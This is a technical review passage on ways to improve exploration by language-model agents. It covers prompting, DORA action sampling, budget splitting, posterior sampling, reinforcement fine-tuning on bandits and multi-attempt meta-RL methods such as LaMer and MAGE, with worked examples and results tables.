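A designer can try to improve exploration without retraining the model. Some methods change only the prompt, so the model still has to decide when to try something new. Others use a program to make some or all of that decision, so the system can explore well even if the model itself explores no better than before.

### Telling the model to explore

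The simplest fix is to add an instruction to the prompt. An extra sentence about unvisited cells helped GPT-4.1 on a partly hidden map, but a hint alone did not help GPT-4 on the five-arm bandit. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested a hint on text games, including TextWorld, where the player has to find and prepare the ingredients of a recipe. The hint was to try a more exploratory command if the model was stuck in a loop or unsure what to do.

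Three of the four models scored lower on TextWorld with the hint than without it. Mistral Small 22B fell from 62% to 51% of the maximum score. On TextWorldExpress, a set of simpler games, three of the four scored higher with the hint. Llama 3.1 8B repeated itself about as often either way, looping 663 times on TextWorld with the hint and 612 times without it.

Such a hint helps only if the model can detect that it is stuck and generate an alternative. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* describes a similar problem with Reflexion, an agent design in which a second language model writes advice after each attempt. In guessing games, the early advice was just to explore untested letters or digits, and it became specific only after most of the uncertainty was gone.

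### Summaries that list the gaps

With a summary, the model no longer has to keep track of past results, but it still makes the choice. In a bandit, this can be far too little help to make the model explore adequately. Gurjar and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B each button's count and average reward on the five-arm problem. At temperature 0, 18 of 20 runs were suffix failures. Average regret over 500 steps was exactly 90 out of a possible 100, which is what would happen if the model pressed a single button throughout each run and that button was the best one in two of the 20 runs. The one successful GPT-4 prompt of 2024 combined a summary with a hint and a chain of thought.

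JafariRaviz and colleagues put more into their summaries, which replaced the log at regular intervals. For the hidden peak, the summary listed the queried points in order and the unexplored gaps between them. For the tree, it gave the best node so far and the nodes available next. For the logic problem, it showed how often the model had set each variable to true or false. With four summaries in 48 queries, Qwen2.5 7B improved from 0.33 to 0.52 on the peak, from 0.71 to 0.82 on the tree and from 0.45 to 0.66 on the logic problem. The simple rules still did better on all three tasks.

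JafariRaviz and colleagues stress that these summaries only organize what the model has already seen. But listing the gaps is part of exploring, and the summary for the peak also included a hint to consider whether the model was stuck near a local maximum. The experiment can't separate these effects from the benefit of a shorter prompt, and it covers only one small model. The method also requires someone to know in advance what a gap looks like, which is easy for a line from 0 to 10 but much harder for, say, a customer's unexplained computer problem.

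### Supplying probabilities, costs and scores

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave the model an estimate of its uncertainty and let the model decide how to use it. Their simplest test has three boxes, one containing a prize worth 1. The player can check a box, which multiplies the final reward by a discount $\gamma$, or guess and end the game. The best rule is to guess if the most likely box has a probability above $\gamma$, and otherwise check that box.

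Suppose the probabilities are 0.68, 0.28 and 0.04. An immediate guess is worth 0.68. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, a player who checks first can't get more than 0.2, so guessing is better. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, checking the first box and then, if necessary, the second is worth

$$0.68 \times 0.9 + 0.32 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.87$$

so checking is better.

Qwen3 8B followed the best rule in 94% of 100 games when the prompt stated the probabilities, compared with 23% when it did not. This comparison exaggerates the improvement in the model's decisions, because nobody can reliably follow the rule without knowing the probabilities. In one published game without them, the model assumed the boxes were equally likely, calculated that it should guess immediately, and did so, which was sensible given what it knew. It is more informative to compare the 94% with the 20% the same model achieved when it had the probabilities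 but not its chain of thought. The model needed both the probabilities and the reasoning to follow the rule reliably.

In realistic tasks, the probabilities have to be estimated. For factual questions that Qwen3 8B could answer with or without a search, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and used past results to correct the confidence it reported. The correction reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029, but the average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

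An agent that decides for itself when to explore can do worse with poor probability estimates than with none. In a coding task, the agent had to guess a file's format from its name or give up some reward to test it, and a small separate network estimated the probability of each format. After reinforcement fine-tuning, agents earned a reward of 0.268 with these estimates and 0.259 without them. With noisy estimates, the reward was 0.251, lower than with no estimates, although Ding and colleagues say that noisy estimates still help. With estimates that were 95% confident in a wrong format, it was 0.203.

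EVOLvE (Nie et al., 2024) adds upper confidence bound (UCB) scores to the model's prompt in bandit problems. These scores already include a bonus for uncertainty, so the model only has to pick the arm with the highest score, and any exploration comes from the formula.

*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* takes the EVOLvE experiments as evidence that language models are hard to combine with confidence intervals. Gurjar and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved performance in EVOLvE more than help in the prompt did. One reason may be that models don't always act on the scores they have. Gemma 2 27B often wrote out the correct upper confidence bound (UCB) scores and then chose a greedy arm anyway. Prompt help that uses UCB scores also requires a task for which someone can calculate them.

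### Sampling whole actions instead of words

Raising the temperature might seem an easier way to make a model try new things. A language model gives each possible next token $v$ a raw score $z_v$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how these scores become probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)}$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, but it does so for each token separately. Suppose a model has written "open the wooden" and gives "door" a probability of 99% and "box" 1%. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "box" rises to about 9% if these are the only candidates. In practice, thousands of words that make no sense there also become more likely, and the same happens at every other position in the command. The model may then produce the same action in different words, or a command the game can't interpret.

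Gurjar and colleagues measured the effect on TextWorld. The table gives average scores as percentages, along with those of their own method, DORA.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 31 | 14 | 0 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 27 | 18 | 22 | 45 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 60 | 40 | 6 | 6 | 74 |

Raising the temperature helped more on the five-arm bandit, where the model can choose a different arm by changing one word, the colour. At a temperature of 1.5, none of Llama 3.1 8B's 20 runs of 500 steps was a suffix failure, and its regret was 35, compared with 49 for the greedy rule. At a temperature of 1, 85% of runs were still suffix failures.

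DORA chooses among complete actions. At each step, the model first says whether it wants to act greedily or explore. If it chooses greedy, it gives its most probable action. If it chooses to explore, it picks a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 10 and lists 20 possible actions in one answer, because repeated requests for a single action tend to produce the same one. A program deletes any action that the agent has already tried after the same observation and scores the rest:

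$$s(a) = 0.8\,\tilde{\mu}(a) - 0.2\,\tilde{\sigma}^2(a), \qquad P(a) \propto \exp(\lambda\, s(a))$$

Here $\tilde{\mu}$ is the average log-probability of the action's tokens and $\tilde{\sigma}^2$ is their variance, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the list. A high variance often indicates a garbled command. The program then samples one action from $P(a)$. If two actions score 0.8 and 0.3, it picks the better one 78% of the time with $\lambda = 2.5$ and over 99% of the time with $\lambda = 10$.

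On TextWorld, Qwen2.5 7B scored 31.4% with ReAct, a standard prompt that asks for a short thought before each action, and 45.4% with DORA (45.5% in the paper's abstract). Llama 3.1 8B's loops, in which it repeated an action after the same observation, fell from 656 with ReAct to 185 with DORA. Much of that drop results from DORA's design, because the program forbids such repeats whenever the model explores.

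New actions alone don't explain the higher scores. When the program picked from the list uniformly at random, Qwen2.5 7B scored 15%, about half its score with a plain prompt, so the model's own probabilities evidently helped separate sensible new actions from useless ones. Timing mattered too, since Qwen2.5 7B fell to 6% with a fixed schedule that explored more at first and less later, although that schedule had worked well on the bandit. So the model decides when to explore and supplies the options, and the program enforces novelty and adds randomness.

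DORA helped little in harder games. In ALFWorld, the three smaller models each scored 2.8%, which is one success in 36 attempts. In Jericho, a collection of long interactive stories, all three did slightly worse with DORA than with ReAct. DORA also needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which most commercial models don't provide.

### Several short runs instead of one long one

JafariRaviz and colleagues split the model's budget of 48 queries equally among up to four independent runs, and the program kept the best result. They did not intervene in the model's choices.

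Splitting a fixed query budget into separate runs provably can't beat the best possible single run, because one run could make all the same queries. Yet splitting the budget usually helped the models. The table compares one run of 48 queries with four runs of 12.

| Player | Hidden peak | Tree | Logic problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.27 → 0.30 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.39 → 0.57 |
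| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.31 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.96 | 0.62 → 0.72 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 → 0.79 | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.66 → 0.71 |

The theorem and the results are compatible because the theorem concerns an ideal player, and the models' single runs were far from ideal. If $q(x)$ is the chance of success with budget $x$, splitting it into $p$ runs helps when

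$$1 - (1 - q(x/p))^p > q(x)$$

JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that if a model's chance of success grows with its budget $x$ as $cx^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, splitting the budget into several short runs helps when that chance is low and stops helping above some threshold. For example, suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time with the full budget and 20% with a quarter of it. The probability that at least one of four short runs succeeds is then $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%. If the figures are 95% and 47.5% instead, that probability is 92%, so splitting does slight harm.

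The tree results suggest that the models did not explore any better within each run. Half of the gateways are good, and the end of a good chain is 12 queries away. A player who picks a gateway at random in each of four runs and follows one chain to its end will find a good chain at least once with probability $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%. Such a player would average about 0.95, close to most of the scores in the table. The exploration comes from restarting with an empty log. This approach has a limit, because with five runs of nine queries no player could reach the end of a good chain.

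Splitting did not always help, although JafariRaviz and colleagues say it improved performance across all models and tasks. Qwen3 4B fell from 0.91 to 0.85 on the tree with two runs, and GPT-5 did slightly worse on the logic problem with three or four. Restarting is also a disadvantage in tasks where each run needs what earlier runs discovered, because independent runs can't share it.

### Posterior sampling with three language models

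*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* builds the whole agent around an existing algorithm. Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps. The agent draws one complete hypothesis about the environment from its current beliefs, acts for a whole attempt as if it were true, and then updates its beliefs. Language models carry out each part in text:

1. One model reads a description of what the agent knows and doesn't know, and writes one plausible hypothesis.
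2. A second model chooses the actions that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. After the attempt, a third model rewrites the description to include the results.

In one test, the agent has eight attempts to open a lock whose code is three different digits, which allows 720 codes. After each attempt, it learns whether each digit is in the right place, elsewhere in the code or absent. Suppose the first hypothesis is 471, and the feedback is that 4 is in the right place, 7 is elsewhere and 1 is absent. The code must then start with 4 and end with 7, which leaves seven possible middle digits. The new description includes these constraints, and the next hypothesis might be 427. The agent tries new codes because the first model keeps proposing ones that are still possible, even though none of the models is prompted to explore.

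With GPT-4o in all three roles, this agent had lower regret than Reflexion and two other designs on both the lock and Wordle, where the agent has six attempts to find a five-letter word. The best of the other designs was not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o, even when it used the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. But with only 20 runs on the lock and 40 on Wordle, the experiments could have missed a moderate difference.

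The models can fail at each of the three steps. On the five-arm bandit, the first model often favoured the arm with the most successes, even at a temperature of 1, so the agent behaved greedily. The model's hypotheses became varied enough only at higher temperatures. In a customer-service task, the initial list of possible causes sometimes left out the real one. The agent did much better when the researchers made sure the list included it.

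RiverSwim exposed errors in planning and updating. In this task, the agent earns 0.005 by staying at the start of a river and 1 by reaching the far end, but each stroke upstream succeeds only 35% of the time. On a river with three positions, regret grew almost linearly with GPT-4o, while with OpenAI's o1-mini it was similar to that of the standard algorithm. With four positions, o1-mini failed too. The descriptions kept giving weight to impossible moves, and even when the hypothesis was accurate, the second model often chose the wrong action. An explicit algorithm therefore supplies a strategy for exploring, but a model can still fail to act on the information in its prompt.

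A weakness of posterior sampling is that it never takes an action already known to be wrong just to gain information. In the lock example, it would test the seven possible middle digits one at a time, which could take seven attempts. An agent willing to enter three untested digits at once could always open the lock within three attempts. A modified version that weighs expected loss against information gained did better on the lock.

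### When a program tries every arm first

Schmied and colleagues had a program try every arm once before the model started choosing. This brought Gemma 2 27B's performance close to UCB's.

The model could evidently use rewards well once they were in its log, so much of its earlier regret came from never collecting them. This agrees with the test in which it calculated UCB scores, where it could choose greedily only while some arm was untried.

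The result is weaker evidence about whether the model explores after the first round. The ordinary greedy rule also starts by trying each arm once, and it still often abandons the best arm. Forcing the model to try each arm once doesn't test whether it would return to an arm whose first reward was low by chance.

Trying every option is also practical only when there are few of them. A program can't try every possible command in a text game, or every pair of elements in Little Alchemy 2, so the model still has to choose which ones to try.

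## Reinforcement fine-tuning on bandit tasks

Prompts and search procedures leave a model's parameters unchanged, so a designer has to supply the same help in every run. Reinforcement fine-tuning changes the parameters by rewarding good play. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 this way, and both had lower regret afterward. *When Greedy Wins*, a preprint from September 2025, finds that training can lower regret by making a model better at greedy play, which sometimes leads it to abandon the best arm permanently.

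### How the training works

The training repeats four steps:

1. A program picks 16 bandits at random from a pool of 512, and the model plays each one for 50 steps. At every step it writes up to 256 tokens of reasoning and an action.
2. The environment returns the reward of the chosen arm. The model receives a penalty of 5 if its text contains no valid action.
3. For each response, the program adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the run and compares the sum with a baseline, an estimate of what the model would usually earn. The difference is the response's advantage.
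4. An update to the parameters makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The update maximizes an objective that John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, with an added penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(c,z)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}_\epsilon(\rho)\,A\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|c)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot|c)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(z|c)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(z|c)}$$

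Here $c$ is the prompt, $z$ is the whole response (reasoning and action), $\mathcal{D}$ is the record of recent play and $A$ is the advantage. $\pi_\theta(z|c)$ is the probability of the response under the current parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\theta_{old}}(z|c)$ is its probability when the model wrote it, so $\rho$ measures how much the update has changed that probability. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and Schmied and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. If a response had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising the probability above 0.12 would not increase the objective further. This keeps a few lucky rewards from changing the model too much at once. The last term, weighted by $\beta = 0.05$, penalizes the model for moving its probabilities away from those of the original model, $\pi_{ref}$.

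The advantage includes later rewards, so an exploratory choice can get credit for what it leads to. But the signal is noisy. Finding an arm with an average reward 0.1 higher per step adds about 5 to the total over 50 steps, while the noise in the main experiment gives that total a standard deviation of about 7. The model therefore needs many runs to learn that exploring was worthwhile. Training used 30,000 updates of 128 responses each, or nearly 77,000 runs, so each bandit in the pool came up about 150 times. Schmied and colleagues tested the models on other bandits, so memorized rewards can't explain the improvement.

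### What changed after training

Training lowered both models' regret on bandits with 5, 10 and 20 arms. It also helped the 2B model recommend films based on short descriptions of users. The untrained models barely matched random choice at this task, while the trained 2B model did about as well as a version of UCB designed for contextual bandits.

On ten arms, the 2B model's coverage fell during the first 10,000 updates, then rose, and after 30,000 updates it was 12 percentage points above its starting level of 40%. On twenty arms, the gain was 13 points. Schmied and colleagues do not explain the early fall. The model may have first learned to repeat arms that had given high rewards, since this is rewarded immediately, and only later learned that trying other arms also increases reward. Even after training, its coverage on ten arms was below the 65% of the untrained 9B and 27B models.

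The amount of reward lost to this low coverage depends on how the arms' average rewards were drawn, which differs between the two versions of the paper. The April 2025 version gives a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the 2026 version gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The regrets plotted for ten arms reach about 70 over 50 steps. Only the normal distribution fits these values, because random choice among ten uniform arms would lose about 20. With normal averages, an agent that always chose the best of four of the ten arms would still lose about 0.5 per step, compared with 0.11 if the averages were uniform.

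Training also reduced copying. In the test with artificial histories, when the history repeated an action at most ten times, the 2B model's share of "frequent" choices fell from 70% to 35%. The share of "other" choices rose from 8% to 35%, so greedy choices can have risen only from about 22% to 30%. Most of the shift was therefore to arms that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far. Some of these may have been untried arms worth testing, but "other" also includes arms that had already given low rewards. The model still often copied actions that the history repeated many times.

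A bonus for exploring had a larger effect on coverage. Schmied and colleagues added 1 to the training reward whenever the model chose an arm it had not yet tried in that run. Coverage rose from about 50% with ordinary training to 70%, and regret fell further. Because the bonus directly rewards what coverage measures, the lower regret is better evidence that the extra tries were useful. However, the bonus rewards only the first try of each arm, so the model could still abandon an arm after one unlucky result, and coverage would not reveal this.

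### Reasoning, imitation and tic-tac-toe

The 2B model needed to write reasoning to benefit much from training. When Schmied and colleagues trained it to answer with an action alone, it barely matched the untrained model using a chain of thought. Limiting responses to 16 or 64 tokens also gave poor results, because the model learned to write short reasoning that did not help it choose. Doubling the usual limit to 512 tokens let the 2B model match the trained 9B model. Training with longer responses required a lot of compute, since a 50-step run can take 25,000 tokens at a limit of 500 per response, and generating text can take up most of the training time.

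Schmied and colleagues recorded 32,000 runs of UCB and trained the 2B model to imitate them. One version of the data contained only UCB's actions, and the other also included its calculations as text. Models trained on either version had about the same regret as UCB, so the 2B model could learn to play well without a chain of thought when the data showed it what to do at every step. Its difficulty under reinforcement fine-tuning seems to have been finding good behaviour from noisy rewards. But imitation requires a good algorithm to copy, and there is no such algorithm for most tasks outside bandits.

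In tic-tac-toe, the model received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training raised the 2B model's average return against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. The average return is the share of wins minus the share of losses, although Schmied and colleagues describe 0.15 as winning 15% of games. Against Monte Carlo tree search, a strong algorithm that simulates many possible continuations of the game, the return rose from −0.95 to 0, the best possible average against a perfect player. The prompt listed the legal moves, and in an ablation without the list, the trained model's return fell from 0.75 to 0.45. These results are evidence that training can improve play in a task with states, but they provide little evidence about exploration, because the whole board is visible and the model could learn good moves over many training games.

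### Did training close the knowing-doing gap?

Schmied and colleagues state in their abstract that training narrows the knowing-doing gap. The evidence for this is indirect, because they ran their test with UCB scores on the untrained 27B model but trained only the 2B and 9B models. Neither the April 2025 version nor the main text of the 2026 version reports the same test on a trained model. In the conclusions of both versions, they attribute less greediness, less copying and better performance to training, but do not mention the gap.

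A model can play better after training without acting on its reasoning more often. It might reason better but act on its conclusions as often as before, or it might learn better actions that have little to do with its reasoning, since the objective rewards the whole response whether or not the action follows from the text. The need for a chain of thought suggests that the text contributes to performance, but it doesn't show how often a correct conclusion leads to the right action. A direct test would give the same model the UCB task before and after training and compare how often it picks the right arm after correct reasoning.

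The 2026 version adds that Schmied and colleagues do not consider reinforcement fine-tuning a complete solution to these faults.

### Three rewards and a teacher

*When Greedy Wins* compares several ways to train the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 on five-arm bandits. The prompt always gave a summary of each arm's tries and average reward instead of the log. Training runs lasted 50 steps and test runs 300.

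One group of models learned from the ordinary payoffs. Another received a regret-based reward,

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{\mu_{a_t} - \min_i \mu_i}{\mu^* - \min_i \mu_i}$$

which is 1 for the best arm and 0 for the worst, whatever the arm happens to pay. This removes luck from the signal but requires the true averages, which a designer has only in a simulation. A third group earned 1 for choosing the same arm as UCB and 0 otherwise, and was free to reason in any way. The last group imitated written UCB calculations, as in the earlier experiment by Schmied and colleagues.

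The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on bandits of the type used in training, with normally distributed payoffs. The last column shows the number of suffix failures, measured from step 150.

| Player | Reward per step, first 50 | Reward per step, all 300 | Steps on best arm | Suffix failures in 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0 |
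| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3 |
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 |
| Trained on payoffs | 0.81 | 1.01 | 79.8% | 3 |
| Trained on regret-based reward | 0.84 | 1.01 | 81.1% | 4 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7% | 6 |
| Imitating UCB's text | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 |

All four kinds of training raised reward considerably. The model rewarded for matching UCB slightly outscored UCB itself, although it abandoned the best arm in six runs and UCB did so in three, too small a difference to rule out chance. The untrained model had no such failures in 64 runs, which is better evidence that this kind of training adds them. But the untrained model avoided them partly by never settling on an arm, and it earned far less than any other player.

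Training did not always make the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model more likely to abandon the best arm. Before training, it failed in 8 of 64 runs. Matching UCB raised this to 11, but imitation lowered it to 6, training on payoffs to 5 and the regret-based reward to 1. The two models trained without a teacher still earned much less than UCB, so their lower failure counts do not mean they had learned to explore well.

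### How a student can outscore its teacher

UCB spends some steps on arms that turn out to be poor. A student that skips most of these tries saves a little reward in nearly every run and loses a lot in the few runs where it gives up on the best arm. Suppose that skipping them saves 5 points in 95% of runs and costs 40 points in the other 5%. The average gain is

$$0.95 \times 5 - 0.05 \times 40 = 2.75$$

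so the student beats its teacher on average regret. Now suppose the runs are ten times as long. The losses grow in proportion, to 400 points, because the student never returns to the best arm. The savings grow slowly, since UCB itself explores less and less. If they reach 7 points, the average becomes $0.95 \times 7 - 0.05 \times 400$, or about −13, and the teacher wins.

The text of the trained models indicates how they came to explore less. The UCB teacher in *When Greedy Wins* adds a bonus of $0.5\sqrt{\ln t/n_a}$ to each arm's average. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to match it on normally distributed payoffs wrote a different bonus in 98% of its responses:

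$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_a+1)}{n_a}}$$

This bonus depends only on how many times the model has tried that arm, so it doesn't change until the model tries the arm again. Suppose arm A averages 1.0 over many tries, and arm B gave a reward of 0 on its only try. Under the teacher's rule, B's score rises from 0.99 at step 50 to 1.19 at step 300, while A's bonus shrinks towards zero, so UCB eventually tries B again. Under the student's rule with $C = 1$, B's score stays at 0.83. If A's average stays above that, the student never returns to B, even if B is the better arm.

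A bonus that doesn't grow with the step number can't be the whole explanation in short runs. The UCB rule that Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated used such a bonus too, and it had suffix failures in only 2% of 100-step runs. The student also made arithmetic errors. In one published response, every bonus it wrote was smaller than its formula gives, such as 0.55 instead of 0.74 for an arm with two tries. When the student departed from its formula, it chose the arm with the best average more than 86% of the time.

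### Why short runs and average reward favour greed

In the table, the greedy rule and UCB had both earned an average reward of 0.91 per step after 50 steps, although a quarter of the greedy runs later abandoned the best arm. Thompson sampling had no suffix failures but earned only 0.77. So in runs as short as those used for training, average reward is the same for UCB and the greedy rule, and lower for Thompson sampling. UCB outperformed the greedy rule only later, once runs stuck on a poor arm had lost enough reward to affect the average.

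Discounting future rewards adds to this pressure toward greedy choices. For the models trained on payoffs or the regret-based reward, *When Greedy Wins* used a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a reward 50 steps ahead counted for only about 8% of an immediate one. Testing an uncertain arm gives up reward now for gains that may arrive slowly over the rest of the run, so the discount makes testing look less worthwhile. For each model, the paper also kept the saved version with the lowest regret, which could again favour a greedy model over one that explores more reliably.

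Rewarding a model for matching UCB gives it immediate credit for each exploratory choice, but may not avoid the problem. UCB chose the arm with the best average in 83% of the first 50 steps and 95% of all 300, so a model could earn most of the reward by always choosing that arm, without learning when UCB chooses another. The reward also treats every mismatch equally, although missing an exploratory choice may have no effect or may keep the model from finding the best arm for the rest of the run.

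*When Greedy Wins* also attributes the drift towards greedy choices to the difficulty of telling which part of a response caused a bad result. Early in training, the model sometimes wrote the correct UCB formula but made arithmetic errors when calculating it, so training may have discouraged the formula itself. The paper suggests rewarding parts of the response separately and giving more weight to the rare steps where exploration matters.

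Training on reward alone does not necessarily produce a greedy agent. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* argues that agents trained only to maximize reward, with no bonus for exploring, can learn to explore under three conditions: the environment has recurring structure, the agent has memory, and training can connect a choice with much later rewards. In a bandit task, fixed payoffs provide the recurring structure and a log in the prompt provides the memory. Short runs and heavy discounting make it harder for training to connect a choice with much later rewards.

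### Unfamiliar rewards

The trained models in *When Greedy Wins* often did well on bandits that differed from their training. They remained competitive in runs six times as long and with ten arms instead of five, while the untrained model's regret rose sharply with ten arms. Models trained on normally distributed payoffs also coped with payoffs of 0 and 1. The trained models did poorly when payoffs became much noisier but the gaps between the arms' averages did not grow. A few results are weak evidence about an arm in those bandits, so settling on one early is a bigger mistake. The model trained on plain payoffs had a slight advantage there.

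Imitation was the least reliable when the payoffs changed. One model had learned UCB's written calculations on payoffs of 0 and 1, so it had seen no negative rewards in that training. On bandits with negative payoffs, it often got simple sums wrong and then ignored its results. In one set of these bandits, it chose an arm other than the one with its own highest UCB score 78% of the time. Lowering all the average payoffs by 1 raised this to 89%, and raising them by 1 reduced it to 44%. The model rewarded for matching UCB's choices on the same 0-and-1 payoffs was much more reliable on the changed payoffs.

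This is a large mismatch between a trained model's written reasoning and its actions, so good play on familiar bandits does not guarantee that the two will agree elsewhere. It differs from the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues measured because many of the scores the model did not follow were wrong, and following them would not always have led to the right arm.

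## Training across many tasks and repeated attempts

The models in the previous section practised one kind of task and had only one attempt at each bandit. Some researchers have since given models several attempts at each task and rewarded them for the whole series. Others have trained models on many kinds of task and tested them on a new kind. Both approaches draw on meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a model over many tasks so that it learns how to adapt within a new one.

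### Why a single attempt gives little reason to explore

In many agent tasks, the only reward is for success at the end of an attempt, so information is useful only if the agent can act on it before the attempt ends. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, compare two training objectives. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward of one attempt:

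$$J_{\text{one}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma_{\text{step}}^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma_{\text{step}}$ is a discount between 0 and 1 for later steps. Their own method, LaMer, allows up to $N$ attempts at the same task and maximizes the total:

$$J_{\text{several}} = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma_{\text{traj}} R_2 + \dots + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{N-1} R_N\right]$$

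Here $R_n$ is the reward of attempt $n$, added up over its steps as in the first formula. The second discount, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, applies to each later attempt. An action in the first attempt now gets credit for a success in the second.

Suppose an agent has to fetch a key from one of several rooms before it runs out of steps. If it goes straight to the likeliest room, it succeeds 30% of the time, and a new guess on the next attempt has the same chance. If it tours the rooms, it gets the key in time only 10% of the time, but it learns where the key is and succeeds on the next attempt with probability 90%. With a single attempt, guessing is better. With two attempts, a reward of 1 for success, $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.6$ and no discount per step, the values are

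$$\text{Guess: } 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \approx 0.43$$

$$\text{Tour: } 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.59$$

Touring is better whenever $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is above one third.

A single attempt can still reward exploration if it is long enough. In a 50-step bandit run, for example, an agent that finds a good arm early can keep choosing it for the remaining steps.

### Learning from a failed attempt

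LaMer carries information from one attempt to the next through the prompt. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt, which starts from the same initial state. The prompt then includes the reflections and the logs of earlier attempts. Training also rewards each reflection according to how well the next attempt goes.

Jiang and colleagues used LaMer to train Qwen3 4B with three attempts per task. For comparison, they trained the same model on single attempts with GiGPO, an algorithm that scores actions relative to others in a group of runs. Both methods used 24 runs per task for each update, but LaMer took about twice as long because its attempts must run one after another. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and WebShop is a simulated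 online shop.

| Task | Untrained, with Reflexion | Trained on single attempts | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6.4 / 9.8 / 12.1 | 41.6 / 43.6 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 52.0 / 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 5.5 / 7.2 / 9.8 | 52.0 / 54.9 / 55.1 | 44.1 / 66.4 / 74.4 |
| WebShop | 2.7 / 3.3 / 3.5 | 73.4 / 74.6 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 84.4 / 89.1 |

LaMer did worse on the first attempt at Minesweeper and WebShop but was well ahead by the third. Of the Minesweeper boards it failed at first, it solved 54% within two more attempts, compared with 6% for the model trained on single attempts. (The paper's abstract swaps the gains for Minesweeper and WebShop.)

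These gains don't prove that the model learned from its failures, because a model could improve by varying its play without remembering earlier attempts. If LaMer's Minesweeper attempts were independent, each with a 44.1% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 83% of the time. LaMer's runs were more varied than those of the model trained on single attempts, though less varied than the untrained model's.

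Changing what the model remembers from earlier attempts provides better evidence. LaMer solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles when it kept only its reflections, but 34.8% when it kept only the logs, fewer than the model trained on single attempts. So on Sokoban, the training objective was not enough without a useful diagnosis of the model's mistakes. Sokoban shows the whole board from the start, so the benefit must come from revising a bad plan rather than discovering hidden information. In Minesweeper, an earlier attempt can reveal where a mine is.

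A larger $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ did not always help. A value of 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and WebShop, and 0.9 on Minesweeper.

### Rewarding improvement between attempts

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, put more weight on the last attempt. If $R_n$ is the reward of attempt $n$, their method rewards the improvement $R_n - R_{n-1}$, counting the reward before the first attempt as zero. Over three attempts, the earlier rewards cancel out:

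$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

In principle, then, the model loses nothing by failing twice to learn how to succeed the third time. In practice, MAGE also discounts later attempts by a factor of 0.6, so the rewards don't cancel completely and early success still earns some reward. If we ignore the discount per step, the first attempt's credit is $0.4R_1 - 0.12R_2 + 0.72R_3$ in MAGE and $R_1 + 0.6R_2 + 0.36R_3$ in LaMer.

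The method also trains the model against varied opponents in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. The model has to work out from earlier games how its current opponent plays. The table gives success rates at the end of a series of attempts, again for Qwen3 4B.

| Training | Kuhn poker | Tic-tac-toe | ALFWorld | Sokoban | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts (GiGPO) | 65.6% | 41.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% | 79.7% |
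| LaMer | 59.4% | 60.2% | 89.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| MAGE | 65.6% | 67.2% | 91.4% | 77.3% | 100% |

MAGE's lead on WebShop is large, but some of its other leads are not. All these scores are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each task had 128 test games. If so, MAGE beat LaMer by two games on ALFWorld. In Kuhn poker, training on single attempts did just as well as MAGE.

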